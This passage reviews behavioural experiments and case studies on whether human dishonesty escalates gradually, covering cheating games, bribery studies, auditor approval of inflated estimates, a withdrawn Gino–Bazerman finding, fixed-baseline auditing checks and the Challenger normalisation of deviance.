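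Afterwards, the continuous cheaters rated their own conduct as less ethical than the other participants rated theirs. They disapproved of continuous cheating about as much as everyone else did. So they hadn't persuaded themselves that it was fine, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people slide into dishonesty by redefining right and wrong. But they expected to feel less ashamed of taking a ream of paper from work than the others did. Perhaps their discomfort fades while their moral judgement stays much the same.

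### Old data, counted again

The remaining three experiments apply the definition of continuous cheating to participants whom other teams had already studied. Reeck and Ariely find this particularly compelling because those teams collected the data for other purposes. This reduces the risk that someone designed the studies to produce continuous cheating, but it doesn't make the results independent of the original ones.

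Reeck and Ariely found that in the dots experiment by Welsh and his co-authors, 12 of the 46 people in the gradual condition (26.1%) cheated continuously, compared with three of the 46 in the abrupt condition (6.5%). Welsh and his co-authors had already reported more cheating in the gradual condition among the same 92 people, so if chance put more cheats in that condition, it would affect both analyses. Reeck and Ariely also found that moral disengagement accounted for part of the difference, but the 95% confidence interval for this indirect effect (0.02 to 1.22) barely excluded zero. They report the same findings for another of the original experiments, with 207 people.

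Another reanalysis used the 25 people whom Garrett and Sharot's team had scanned. By the new definition, 13 of them cheated continuously when lying helped them and hurt the partner, 18 when it helped both, and two when it cost them money. The two papers share a researcher, Ariely, as well as these participants.

The last reanalysis is the most informative about repetition, although Reeck and Ariely present it as evidence about unfairness. In a 2014 experiment by Sharma and colleagues, 89 people played four paid rounds of the dots game. Before each round they played a rigged slot machine, which always gave some of them $2.50 and took $2.50 from the rest.

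| Round | Continuous cheaters among 42 winners | Continuous cheaters among 47 losers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 (19%) | 18 (38%) |
| 2 | 11 (26%) | 25 (53%) |
| 3 | 10 (24%) | 26 (55%) |
| 4 | 11 (26%) | 31 (66%) |

Both groups had the same number of chances to cheat, but the winners' cheating barely changed after the second round, so repetition alone does not seem to be enough to make people cheat more. Cheating rose steadily among the people who lost more money every round. It grew along with their losses, as it would for a manager who hides a larger shortfall each year because the business keeps getting worse. The winners may have felt less need to cheat as their winnings grew, which could have masked some effect of repetition. Even so, these figures suggest that pressure matters at least as much as habit.

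Reeck and Ariely say they have posted the data and analysis code for their own three experiments on ResearchBox, an online repository. Their statement does not cover the three reanalyses.

### A warranty estimate and some spare mugs

*Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* reports the experiment closest to accounting. In it, 65 controllers and 69 executive MBA students each played the controller of a division that had begun selling a product with a ten-year warranty, and had to consider how much to record for future repairs.

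The division's profit before any warranty cost was $42 million, and it needed $40.5 million for the company to meet analysts' forecasts. A warranty cost of $1.5 million would hit that target exactly, and anything higher would miss it. Seven experienced controllers whom the researchers consulted judged the $1.5 million figure to be serious, intentional earnings management.

The minor offence was giving employees leftover mugs and polo shirts. Company policy barred employees from having marketing items, but the finance chief wanted cheap year-end gifts quickly, and the stock was otherwise going to charity or recycling. Half of the participants decided about the gifts before the warranty, and half decided about the warranty first. The researchers compared people who broke the gift rule before the warranty decision with people who broke it afterwards. Scores ran from −3, for recording $1.5 million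 or less, to +3, for $2 million or more, so a lower score means more misreporting.

| Finance chief | Broke the gift rule after the warranty decision | Broke the gift rule before it |
|---|---|---|
| Kind, relaxed about targets | −0.78 | −1.11 |
| Harsh, aggressive about targets | −0.92 | +0.67 |

Only the difference under the harsh finance chief was statistically significant, and there, unexpectedly, people who had already broken the minor rule misreported less. The researchers suggest that an unpleasant boss made these participants more alert to the harm they might do, and that they refused to go further for him. They support this with a correlation among 24 people.

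The comparison may also be biased, because it covers only the 94 of 134 participants who chose to break the gift rule, and half of all participants made that choice after deciding about the warranty. If the first decision influenced the second, the two groups no longer contain the same kinds of people. Of the 94, 52 decided about the warranty first and 42 decided about the gifts first. That difference could be chance, but it hints that the order affected who broke the rule.

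The researchers asked what *other* controllers would record, a common way to discourage participants from giving the respectable answer. The scores therefore reflect participants' beliefs about colleagues as much as their own intentions. A participant who thought worse of the profession after the gift decision would score the same as one who had become more willing to misreport.

The researchers deliberately kept the minor offence out of the accounts to isolate psychological numbing. If participants had first misstated a small estimate and then faced a large one, any increase in dishonesty might have come from commitment to the earlier decision. The result therefore counts against the idea that breaking any rule makes people respect all rules less, but not against the pressures that mattered most at WorldCom. The researchers also note that a single harmless breach may be too little, and that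 a series of them might have had an effect.

In a companion experiment, about 80 auditors read the same case and rated the risk of fraud. Their ratings were almost the same whether or not the controller had broken the gift rule, which fits the first experiment. But they rated the risk higher when the finance chief was harsh, even though participants in the first experiment had been at least as ready to misreport for the kind one.

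### From minutes of play to years of accounts

Researchers in this field often use Bernard Madoff as an example. Gino, Ordóñez and Welsh (2014) recount in *How Unethical Behavior Becomes Habit* that his fraud began with misreporting to cover relatively small losses and grew over 15 years to $65 billion. In Reeck and Ariely's second experiment, by contrast, a participant could gain at most $1.80 by cheating through a whole round.

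Small stakes could distort the results in either direction, since people may cheat more readily over pennies or take more trouble to cheat when there is a fortune to win. Reeck and Ariely list the small sums among their limitations. They also note that their participants repeated one kind of act in quick succession, and add that people may be less likely to slide when their transgressions are further apart or of different kinds. A finance director prepares quarterly accounts three months apart, which leaves time to feel guilty, talk to a lawyer or look for another job.

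The games also leave out most of the pressures that keep a manager misreporting. A student who has lied about the dots 40 times can answer the 41st trial honestly without being asked about the first 40, but an executive who stops misstating profit has to report the reversal, and perhaps explain it. The executives whom Suh and colleagues interviewed had also slid into misreporting by taking cues from coworkers or obeying superiors, whereas most of these volunteers cheated alone. For these reasons, escalation could well be stronger in a company than in a laboratory.

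Companies also have safeguards that the games lacked, including auditors, penalties and colleagues who might refuse to book an improper entry, as several people at WorldCom did. The rates of cheating in the games therefore can't be used to estimate what share of finance directors would go from small manipulations to fraud. Even in the gradual condition of the 92-person dots experiment, where only their own reluctance held participants back, 34 of the 46 did not end up cheating continuously.

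The experiments make it more plausible that a gradual path can matter apart from the arithmetic of reversal, but they haven't shown how much it adds when each overestimate also lowers the next period's profit. To find out, researchers could give volunteers a profit target over several rounds, deduct each overestimate from the next round's result, and randomly choose who can make a small overestimate at the start. If those people later misreported by more than the reversals required, the excess would measure the psychological effect of the gradual path.

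## Experiments in which people go straight to the large offence

People sometimes cheat less seriously when temptation builds gradually. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), by the psychologist Nils Köbis and three colleagues at VU Amsterdam, reports four experiments in which people could bribe an official. In all four, people were more likely to give a large bribe when they could do so at once than when they first had the chance to give a small one. The researchers call this pattern a "steep cliff".

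### A banquet or a holiday

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, 86 students in the first study each played the head of a construction company. Over five rounds, they bid against a rival for a public contract worth $120,000. Bids could not exceed $50,000, and the higher bidder won. Equal bidders split the contract and received $60,000 each, but if the student had bribed an official, the official would give the student the whole contract after a tie. Computer programs played the rival and the official.

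In the abrupt condition, students could invite the official on a private holiday, which won them every later tie. In the gradual condition, they could first invite the official to a banquet, which won them only some ties, and then add the holiday to win them all. Both routes cost the same in total. The Association for Psychological Science reports that the banquet gave an advantage in a quarter of later rounds, but Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption*, which Köbis co-wrote, puts the figure at half of later ties.

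The odds of giving the large bribe were 4.82 times as high in the abrupt condition. Jacobs, in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*, gives this figure while describing the first study, so it probably comes from those 86 students. The share of students who gave the bribe differed by a smaller factor. If 20% had given it in the gradual condition, the ratio would imply about 55% in the abrupt condition. If 50% had, it would imply about 83%. With so few students, the true ratio could be well above or below 4.82.

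Later studies changed the game and still found that large bribes were more common when people could give them straight away. The changes make the result more convincing. One version ran online with a larger group. The second study added a condition with a second bribe smaller than the first. In the third, players earned real money in proportion to their winning bids. In the fourth, real people played every role for higher stakes, so a bribe could cost another participant money.

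The researchers kept the payoffs constant, so the holiday was not a better deal in the abrupt condition. Participants in all four studies rated the large bribe as less moral than the small one, so they did not choose it because they thought it was harmless. The same team ran all four studies, which is a limitation because some well-known findings in the field have failed to replicate, but the team published its data and materials.

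### One excuse or two

Köbis and his colleagues suggest that a single large bribe is easier to justify than two bribes in a row, because each additional corrupt act "poses another threat to one's self-image" (quoted in Jacobs). Someone who bribes an official once can call it an exception, but after paying for the banquet they need another excuse to pay for the holiday.

Bandura's theory of moral disengagement predicts the opposite, since it implies that each small step needs only a slightly better excuse than the last. Both ideas could be right in different situations. The café furniture supplier who lowers the bad-debt allowance from 5% to 4%, and later to 3%, is adjusting the same line in the accounts and may hardly think of each cut as a new decision. Inviting an official to a banquet and then on a holiday involves two separate acts, both plainly bribes.

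The experiments don't show that excuses explain the result. According to Scientific American, the reason is still unknown, and another possibility is that a sudden opportunity makes people feel they are finally getting what they deserve.

### The last chance to cheat

People also cheat more when they think they are about to lose the opportunity. In *Cheating at the end to avoid regret*, Effron, Bryan and Murnighan (2015) gave more than 2,500 people a total of over 25,000 opportunities to cheat. In three of the four experiments, people flipped a coin in private and earned money if they reported the winning side. The odds of cheating were almost three times as high at the end of a series as earlier in it.

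Researchers can estimate how many people lied about a private coin flip, though they can't tell whether any one report is a lie. If 60% of people report the winning side when about 50% should have got it, roughly a fifth of the losers must have lied.

The researchers varied how many flips people expected, but gave everyone the same number, to separate the effect of a last chance from the effect of repetition. Kellogg Insight's *Employees Are More Likely to Cheat on Their Way out the Door* (2016) reports that among people who expected seven flips but got eight, cheating jumped on the seventh and fell on the eighth. If people had been growing steadily more comfortable with lying, they should have cheated at least as much on the eighth flip as on the seventh.

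In the fourth experiment, temporary research assistants reviewed short essays and billed by the minute, unaware that the researchers could see how long they took. They were more likely to overbill on the last essay.

Effron and colleagues concluded that people cheated at the end because they expected to regret passing up the money. They found no support for the idea that repeated temptation had weakened people's moral standards or self-control. The case for regret is weaker than the case against gradual escalation. Once people heard about the eighth flip, they may well have seen it as their new last chance, in which case regret should have kept cheating high. They may also have wondered whether the extra flip meant that someone had noticed the cheating.

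The last-chance effect is a rival explanation for any experiment that finds more cheating late in a series than early. But it can't explain why people in the gradual condition of the dots game cheated more than people in the abrupt condition, because the last rounds were the same for both. It also doesn't easily explain why lies about the penny jar grew fairly steadily over 60 trials, which is probably too long a series for the effect.

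Most managers who misstate profit differ from a participant on the seventh flip because they expect to report again next quarter. A finance chief who has already resigned is in a more similar position.

### Large temptations first

If cheating makes later cheating more likely, people who have faced a strong temptation to lie should keep lying more when the temptation shrinks. Belot and van de Ven (2019), in *Is Dishonesty Persistent?*, tested this with a game between buyers and sellers. Each seller drew a green card for a good product or a red card for a bad one, then told the buyer which it was, and could lie if the card was red.

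With high stakes, a seller earned €30 if the buyer guessed "green" and nothing otherwise. With low stakes, the seller earned €18 or €12, so a successful lie gained only €6. The researchers randomly assigned groups to start with high or low stakes and switched them halfway through. In the first experiment, with 138 students, sellers with red cards lied at these rates:

| Order of stakes | First half | Second half |
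|---|---|---|
| Low, then high | 48% | 54% |
| High, then low | 87% | 27% |

Sellers who started with high stakes lied far more in the first half than those who started with low stakes, but they didn't keep this up in the second half. When they moved to low stakes, they lied less than the other group had at low stakes. The sellers who moved from low stakes to high resemble the people in the gradual condition of the bribery game. They lied 54% of the time at high stakes, compared with 87% for sellers who faced high stakes immediately.

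But lying may simply have become less common as the session went on. Belot and van de Ven therefore ran a second experiment with 188 people, some of whom had low stakes throughout. Those sellers did lie less over time, and in the second half they lied 49% of the time. Sellers whose stakes had dropped from high to low lied 37% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference. The researchers concluded that past temptation had no lasting effect in either direction.

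This experiment directly tests whether early dishonesty leads to more, because the researchers randomly varied the early temptation to lie. But someone who has just been playing for €30 may think a €6 gain too small to lie for, and that contrast could hide a real habit. Each half also lasted only six to eight rounds, and Belot and van de Ven note that habits take time to form.

Their results are consistent with earlier experiments. They cite a review by Abeler and colleagues of 90 experiments in which people privately saw a random outcome, such as a coin toss or die roll, and were paid based on what they reported. When people made repeated decisions, they did not clearly become more or less truthful.

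### Paying for one round or for all of them

Some researchers suspect that the payment rule explains why lies grow in some experiments and not in others. In the penny-jar experiment, participants believed that one randomly chosen trial would count towards their pay. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* reports a study that paid people for every correct trial and found that dishonesty tended to fall. The paper suggests this happened because people got used to the reward as the money came in.

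Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, tested the payment rule directly. They asked 76 students to roll a virtual die 20 times and write down each result, with higher numbers earning more. The students believed that nobody could check, but the computer recorded the true results. When the researchers paid for one random round, the share of students who lied rose over the series. When they paid for every round, the share rose and then fell.

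Wu and colleagues argue that people's lying stops increasing once they are satisfied with their earnings. In two further experiments, they paid everyone for all 20 rounds and varied the basic fee. In one, students with no basic fee lied 3.4 times on average, and those with a fee of 8 yuan lied 1.5 times. In the other, students whose fee was 10% of what they had called their ideal pay lied 3.9 times on average, and those whose fee was 60% lied 1.1 times. In both experiments, lying increased over the rounds only in the group with the lower pay.

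However, the first two experiments contradict each other on students who were paid for every round and received no basic fee. Lying among these students rose and then fell in the first experiment, but kept rising in the second. Wu and colleagues suggest that those in the second experiment lied more because they had to add up their earnings every five rounds. In the second experiment, the two groups' trends also did not differ significantly on the standard statistical test.

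The payment explanation also doesn't fit Belot and van de Ven's results. They too paid participants for one randomly chosen round, yet lying fell when the stakes stayed low. The payment rule may affect how lying develops, but it can't explain all the conflicting results.

The effect of the basic fee is more useful for understanding accounting. Like the rigged slot machine experiment, it suggests that people lie more when they fall short of what they want. A manager who keeps missing a profit target is in that position.

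### A chance to say no

The experiments differ in other ways that could explain their results.

| Experiment | Did people have to cheat to reach the later temptation? | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems with rising pay | No | Amount of cheating |
| Penny jar | No | Size of each lie |
| Coin flips | No | Share of people lying |
| Red and green cards | No | Share of sellers lying |
| Banquet and holiday | Apparently yes | Whether people gave the large bribe |

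The most important difference seems to be whether people had to cheat in a small way before they could cheat in a large one. In the maths experiment, a student who was honest at 25 cents still got the chance to cheat at $2.50. In the bribery game, the holiday was added to the banquet, so a student who didn't offer the banquet apparently never got the chance to offer the holiday. In the version of the game in *Who Doesn’t?* (2015), an earlier paper by the same team, only people who had given the small bribe could decide whether to give the large one, and a considerable proportion never got that far.

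The extra decision could produce a large difference by itself. Suppose people accept any opportunity to bribe 26% of the time, regardless of their earlier decisions. Then 26% give the large bribe in the abrupt condition, but only about 7% (26% × 26%) do in the gradual condition, where they have to say yes twice. The odds ratio is about 4.8, almost exactly the published figure, even though the small bribe has not changed anyone's willingness to give the large one.

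Real decisions are not independent. People who pay for a banquet are probably more willing than average to pay for a holiday, which would make the difference smaller. But the bribery result still doesn't refute the idea that small offences lead to larger ones, because the banquet may have made some people more willing to pay for the holiday while giving many others a chance to drop out.

The gradual condition also let a student who wanted a modest advantage pay for the banquet and stop there. In the abrupt condition, the same student had to either pay for the holiday or offer no bribe. A count of large bribes leaves out the banquet, which a measure of the amount of cheating would include as a partial offence.

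The speed of the decisions is a less convincing explanation. Köbis told the Association for Psychological Science that people may be especially reluctant to repeat a corrupt act when decisions come in rapid succession. But the penny-jar trials also came in rapid succession, and people's lies still grew. Reeck and Ariely expect nearly the opposite of Köbis, that people are less likely to move on to larger offences when more time passes between them.

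It may also matter whether people know that a larger opportunity is coming. Belot and van de Ven cite a coin-tossing study by Ruffle and Wilson (2018) in which people knew in advance that the stakes would rise. Such people can stay honest while lying pays little and lie when it pays more. That would look like escalation, even though the early rounds had not changed their willingness to cheat.

Researchers could test the effect of the extra decision by randomly assigning people to four versions of the bribery game:

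- Players can offer only the holiday.
- Players can offer the banquet, and only those who do can then offer the holiday.
- Players can offer the banquet, and everyone can then offer the holiday.
- A colleague has already taken the official to the banquet, and everyone can then offer the holiday.

The total cost of reaching the full advantage would have to be the same in every version. If large bribes were rarer only in the second version, the extra decision would explain the published result. If large bribes were most common in the fourth version, that would be good evidence that a small offence can draw people into a larger one without their ever having to choose it. Telling half the players about the holiday at the start would show whether knowing about it in advance matters, and leaving a day between decisions for some players would test the effect of speed.

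The fourth version is closest to the path that Schrand and Zechman describe. A manager who sincerely overestimates profit has no small offence to refuse at the start. The first decision about whether to do wrong comes when the results disappoint, and by then the reversal has made an honest report more painful. A manager who refuses may face much the same decision again, as WorldCom's controller did once the spare accruals ran low.

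## Whether watchdogs overlook gradual change

A misstatement can keep growing only while auditors, directors and regulators fail to stop it. If they compare this year's figure with last year's instead of with the accounting rules, they may accept in small steps an error they would have rejected if it had appeared all at once.

Watchdogs could overlook gradual change whatever the manager's intentions. A manager who was dishonest from the start might raise the misstatement slowly because small changes attract fewer questions, while one who slid into dishonesty might be caught by a careful auditor in the second year. The experiments on cheaters can't show whether watchdogs miss gradual change, because they tested only how people behave when tempted.

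### Reasoning from last year's approval

The main theory is the "induction mechanism" that Tenbrunsel and Messick described in 2004. Under this mechanism, as Gino and Bazerman explain in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009), people use past actions as benchmarks for new ones. If last year's accounts were acceptable, they reason, accounts that differ only slightly must be acceptable too. Like a proof by mathematical induction, this reasoning moves from each case to the next, but every step adds a small error. An auditor who accepts any change of up to $2,000 a year could be $10,000 from the correct figure after five years without ever making an exception.

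Gino and Bazerman illustrate the idea with an imaginary auditor. In the first version, a client's accounts are clean for three years and break the law in places in the fourth. In the second, the client begins stretching the rules in the second year, goes further in the third, and reaches the same point in the fourth. They expected the auditor to be much less likely to refuse to sign in the second version.

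The auditor might sign because the change was too slow to notice, or because the auditor noticed it and came to think of it as normal. The auditor may also see the problem clearly but realise that objecting now means explaining last year's signature. A manager who can't stop misstating profit without admitting to earlier misstatements is in much the same position. A better calculation would help an auditor who hasn't noticed the change, but one who is defending an earlier signature may need to be replaced.

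### A jar that held ten dollars

Gino and Bazerman tested the idea in four experiments, mostly on students. In the first, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar of pennies, each shown with an estimate of how much money was in the jar. For 16 rounds, they decided whether to approve the estimate. To approve it, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%.

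The jar always held about $10. For the 38 people in the abrupt condition, the estimates stayed at about $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the 38 in the gradual condition, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in round 11. From then on, both groups saw identical estimates.

The researchers modelled the pay on auditors' conflict of interest. Approvers earned 4% of every estimate they accepted and nothing for rejecting one. The computer checked one decision in ten and fined the approver $5 for accepting an estimate that was more than 10% out. An approver who knew that the jar held $10 but accepted an estimate of $14 would have earned 56 cents against an expected fine of 50 cents, a gain of only about 6 cents a round. Accepting a false estimate below $12.50 would have lost the approver money on average.

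Over rounds 11 to 16, people in the gradual condition approved 52% of the estimates, and people in the abrupt condition approved 24%. The other three experiments varied the task or the pay:

| Experiment | People | What approvers were paid for | Approved, gradual | Approved, abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Accepting estimates | 52% | 24% |
| 2 (rounds 11 and 12 only) | 74 | Accepting estimates | 43% | 12% |
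| 3, with incentives | 73 | Accepting estimates | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without incentives | 75 | Taking part | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | Judging correctly | 19% | 3% |

In the second experiment, participants stopped approving others' estimates after round 12 and made their own, which earned money only if they were within 10% of the truth. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23. The slow rise had apparently changed how much people thought the jar held, though not enough to make $14 look right. Gino and Bazerman acknowledged that people in the gradual group may instead have thought they could get away with a higher figure.

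In the third experiment, half of the participants received a fixed fee, so they had nothing to gain from approving. They approved less often than the other half, but still approved gradual changes more often than abrupt ones. Removing the payment for approval reduced approvals by about as much as making the change abrupt did. If that result were sound, a board worried about lenient auditors would have as much reason to look at who pays them as at how fast the accounts are changing.

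In the third experiment, Gino and Bazerman also looked for signs that people hadn't registered any wrongdoing. After the approvals, participants completed word fragments such as "F R _ _ _", which could become "fraud" or "fruit". The gradual group produced an average of 0.96 words related to unethical behaviour, compared with 1.34 in the abrupt group. The gradual group also decided faster, in 5.6 seconds instead of 7.4. Gino and Bazerman took both differences as evidence of a bias outside people's awareness. But a sudden 40% jump is surprising and may well make people pause and think of fraud. The differences show that the gradual group was less suspicious, but an unconscious bias isn't needed to explain that.

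The fourth experiment removed the conflict of interest by paying approvers $1 for each correct judgement. The gradual group still accepted 19% of the inflated estimates.

Even taken at face value, these results may reflect learning more than ethics. Nobody told the approvers how much was in the jar or whether they had judged correctly. The abrupt group learned what $10 in pennies looks like from ten accurate estimates in a row. The gradual group saw the same photographs with increasingly wrong estimates, which were outside the 10% limit from round 4 onwards. An approver who relied on those estimates was reasoning sensibly from bad information. Auditors who learn what is normal for a client from the client's own accounts could make the same mistake without lowering their standards.

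Gradual change doesn't easily explain why approval in the gradual group jumped between rounds 11 and 12. In round 11, the estimate rose by roughly the usual 40 cents, but only 26% approved it. In round 12, the estimate hardly changed, and 61% approved. The second and third experiments produced similar jumps. Gino and Bazerman suggested that participants might have rewarded estimators for crossing the line only slightly, or become less sensitive to repeated violations. Neither idea explains why round 11 should stand out for people who had watched the estimates climb all along. The photograph shown in round 11 might explain it, if it made the jar look emptier and everyone saw the same one.

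The paper also contains a small statistical error. It reports a test on 200 observations for the second experiment, but 74 people judging two rounds made only 148 decisions. The test gives the published statistic, 24.10, if someone enters the percentages (43 and 12 out of 100) as counts of decisions. The actual counts give about 17.8, which still indicates a large difference, so the error doesn't change the conclusion. A researcher would need the original data to check much more than this.

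### The co-author withdraws his support

Bazerman said he had never had access to the raw data for the four experiments and did not have what he would need to reproduce the published results. He reported this on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors state who collected the data for each joint study. He also said that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four experiments.

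In a message dated February 25, 2025, Bazerman added that he had taken part in a direct replication of "a representative study in this paper". A direct replication repeats the original procedure as closely as possible. This one did not confirm the original results, and Bazerman wrote that he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them.

In his message, Bazerman doesn't say which of the four experiments the team repeated, how many people took part or what share of estimates they approved. The effect may have vanished or just been much smaller than before. A failed replication can also result from a different population or a flaw in the new study. But Bazerman's withdrawal is stronger evidence against the finding than an outsider's failed replication would be, because he had reason to hope the finding would hold up and knew the original design better than most critics.

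On the same day, Bazerman posted a nearly identical message on Many Co-Authors about a 2010 paper that he wrote with Gino and Lisa Shu. Readers could easily confuse the two replications, but the one behind this message did not test gradual change. In *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, Li, Moore and colleagues (2025) tested whether chance outcomes affect how ethical people think a decision was. Their prespecified main analysis did not replicate the original result.

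*Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023), by Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson of the blog Data Colada, introduced evidence of fraud in four other papers that Gino co-wrote. In 2025 Gino became the first faculty member in Harvard's history to lose tenure, according to GBH's *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025). Gino continues to deny wrongdoing (Ethics Unwrapped, *Learning from an academic scandal*). The evidence about those four papers does not show that anyone fabricated the data for the jar experiments. The reasons not to rely on the jar experiments are that a replication failed and that the co-author never held the data.

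The failed replication doesn't show that real auditors are good at spotting slow change. The approvers in the jar experiments saw 16 estimates in one sitting and could remember the first when judging the last. An auditor sees one set of accounts a year, and the person who reviewed the first set may have left. Gradual change could therefore be harder to catch in a company than in a laboratory, but the jar experiments don't measure how much harder.

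The induction mechanism is still a reasonable hypothesis, but the jar experiments are not reliable evidence for it. Most people will recognise the way of thinking it describes, which may be part of why the original result was so easy to believe.

### Signs from real companies

Real misstatements provide some indirect evidence. Dyck and colleagues found that auditors exposed frauds at Arthur Andersen's former clients at more than three times the rate at other companies. The old auditors may have grown used to figures that a newcomer would question. But the new auditors were also alert to fraud after Enron and had no earlier approvals of their own to defend, and the difference in rates doesn't separate these explanations.

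The SEC may also respond more to sudden events than to slow ones. Restatements prompted most of the investigations that Chu and colleagues traced, and runs of beaten forecasts prompted none. But a restatement is also much better evidence of a misstatement than a run of beaten forecasts.

Comparing one period with the last can also fail when the fraud itself hides the change, as it did at WorldCom. False entries kept the company's reported line costs near 42% of revenue, so a watchdog who looked only at that ratio would have found almost no change to question. An auditor who relied on it, even one alert to gradual change, could have missed the fraud.

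An experiment could separate these explanations better than the jar game did. Researchers could give professional auditors several years of accounts for a fictional client, with the final year identical for everyone. Some auditors would see the bad-debt allowance fall in steps, and others all at once. Half of each group would have approved the earlier years themselves, while the rest would take over from another auditor. If only those who had approved the earlier accounts were lenient about the final year, defending a past decision would be a better explanation than failing to notice the change.

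### Checking against a fixed baseline

An auditor can avoid overlooking gradual change by comparing each figure with a standard that doesn't change when someone approves a new figure. Suppose customers owe the café furniture supplier $200,000 at the end of every year and never pay 5% of it. The manager lowers the bad-debt allowance by one percentage point a year, and the auditor asks for an explanation whenever a difference exceeds $3,000.

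| Year | Allowance | Amount set aside | Difference from last year | Difference from the 5% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | $10,000 | – | $0 |
| 1 | 4% | $8,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 2 | 3% | $6,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| 3 | 2% | $4,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| 4 | 1% | $2,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |

An auditor who compares each year with the one before never asks a question, even when the allowance is a fifth of what it should be. With the fixed baseline and the same $3,000 limit, the auditor asks one in year two. This benefit comes from arithmetic, so the fixed baseline would help even if people noticed gradual change as readily as abrupt change. The check is therefore useful well beyond accounting, for instance to someone comparing an AI developer's latest safety framework with its first version instead of the previous one.

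The retrospective review in the PCAOB's fraud standard works similarly, using the share of bills that customers failed to pay as the baseline. A $2,000 shortfall in one year could be bad luck, but shortfalls of $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000 in successive years are much harder to put down to chance.

A fixed baseline also produces false alarms, because businesses change. If the café trade really has recovered and only 3% of bills now go unpaid, the manager is right to lower the allowance, and the auditor will question an accurate figure. This does little harm if the manager can show the payment records. The auditor should then move the baseline to 3% and cite those records as the reason. The original problem would return if the auditor moved it because last year's auditor accepted 3%.

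The baseline also has to be sound. An auditor who used WorldCom's line-cost ratio from early 2000 as the standard, as its executives did, would have relied on a figure that improper accrual releases had lowered. The auditor could instead have checked against Sprint's ratio or the bills from the networks that carried WorldCom's calls, which WorldCom's managers had not adjusted.

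## What separates escalation from repetition, disposition and revision

A fixed baseline can reveal that the café furniture supplier's bad-debt allowance fell short by $2,000, then $4,000, then $6,000. It can't reveal why the shortfall grew, and the slippery-slope account is a claim about why. A series of lapses is an escalation only if it meets three conditions:

- The lapses grow.
- The same standard applies to all of them.
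- Earlier lapses make later ones likelier or larger.

A lapse here means a failure to meet a standard still in force. The causal condition matters most in practice, because preventing the first lapse would prevent the later ones only if the first helped cause them.

Criminologists usually define escalation more broadly. In *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers*, Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies with at least five years of data on corporate offending. They use "escalation" for offending that becomes more serious or specialised, whatever the cause. In *A longitudinal study of escalation in crime seriousness*, Liu, Francis and Soothill (2011) distinguish escalation associated with going through the criminal justice system from that associated with getting older. Someone whose crimes became more serious only with age would meet the growth condition but not the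 causal one.

Lapses can also grow in several ways. *The Escalation of Deception in Organizations* (2008) models how an undetected lie can make later deception easier, more severe and more widespread. A series of lapses that shrinks in dollars may still grow in the number of people involved, so an investigator should choose a measure before looking at the record.

The standard also has to allow for the size of the organisation. Suppose the supplier underestimates bad debts by 1% of its customers' bills every year, while those bills grow from $200,000 to $400,000 and then $600,000. The shortfalls are $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, as before, but the error has not grown relative to the business.

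### Other ways to produce a growing record

Repeated lapses of constant size can look like escalation if someone adds them up, because each one raises the running total. The number of known lapses can also rise because people are looking harder. Kluin and colleagues point out that regulators who find a serious violation often return to check on it, and may find other violations on the second visit.

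A lasting disposition, such as a manager's carelessness or a company's weak controls, can cause every lapse in a series without any lapse causing another. *Non-financial corporate misconduct and earnings restatements* found that companies penalised for breaking non-financial regulations were more likely to restate their accounts in later years. A safety violation doesn't reduce later profit through an accounting reversal, so a common cause seems more likely than the violation leading to the misstatement. The paper suggests that attempts to boost reported performance can drive both kinds of misconduct. But a large fine lowers profit, which could give a manager a new reason to misstate it.

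Rising outside pressure is harder to separate from escalation, because earlier lapses create pressure of their own. Suppose a firm's income before any manipulation is 95 in year one and 90 in year two. If the manager reports 100 in year one and that becomes the forecast for year two, the manager has to overstate profit by 10 to meet it. If the manager had reported 95, an overstatement of 5 would have been enough. The series is an escalation, but only half of the second misstatement comes from the first. The other half comes from the decline in business, and preventing the first lapse would not have removed that pressure.

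A company that openly loosens an internal limit and then keeps to the new one has revised its rule without breaking it. The new limit may still give less protection, so a run of revisions can matter as much as a run of breaches. This is particularly relevant to organisations that write their own rules, as AI developers do with safety frameworks. Dates help to distinguish revision from breach, because a company that exceeded a limit before relaxing it has done both.

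### The Challenger launches

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew. Rubber-like seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of a booster rocket and let hot gas through. O-rings had suffered damage on flights for years. The night before the launch, engineers at a NASA contractor objected to launching because of the forecast cold, but NASA's managers went ahead.

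A presidential commission reported broken rules and suppressed information, which made it look as though NASA managers had knowingly gambled on the Challenger launch to keep to the schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan believed this at first, and chose the launch as an example of organisational misconduct. She changed her mind when she read the documents and found that the three most controversial "violations" complied with NASA's own rules (Vaughan, 2004, *Theorizing disaster*).

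In 1985, after severe O-ring damage, NASA managers placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle's boosters, then waived it before every remaining flight that year. Members of the commission that investigated the Challenger accident took "waived" to mean "ignored", but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception to a rule after an extra engineering review.

Vaughan found that in launch after launch, engineers discovered damage, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The first time, they set a numerical limit. When the next mission succeeded, that decision became a precedent for flying with damage again. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers also added a heat-resistant putty, and their repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

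Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance, in which members of a group come to see as normal what outsiders would see as a departure from safe practice. Managers and engineers gradually accepted more erosion of the seals, which Vaughan describes as "an incremental descent into poor judgment". She attributes the accident to "mistake, not misconduct".

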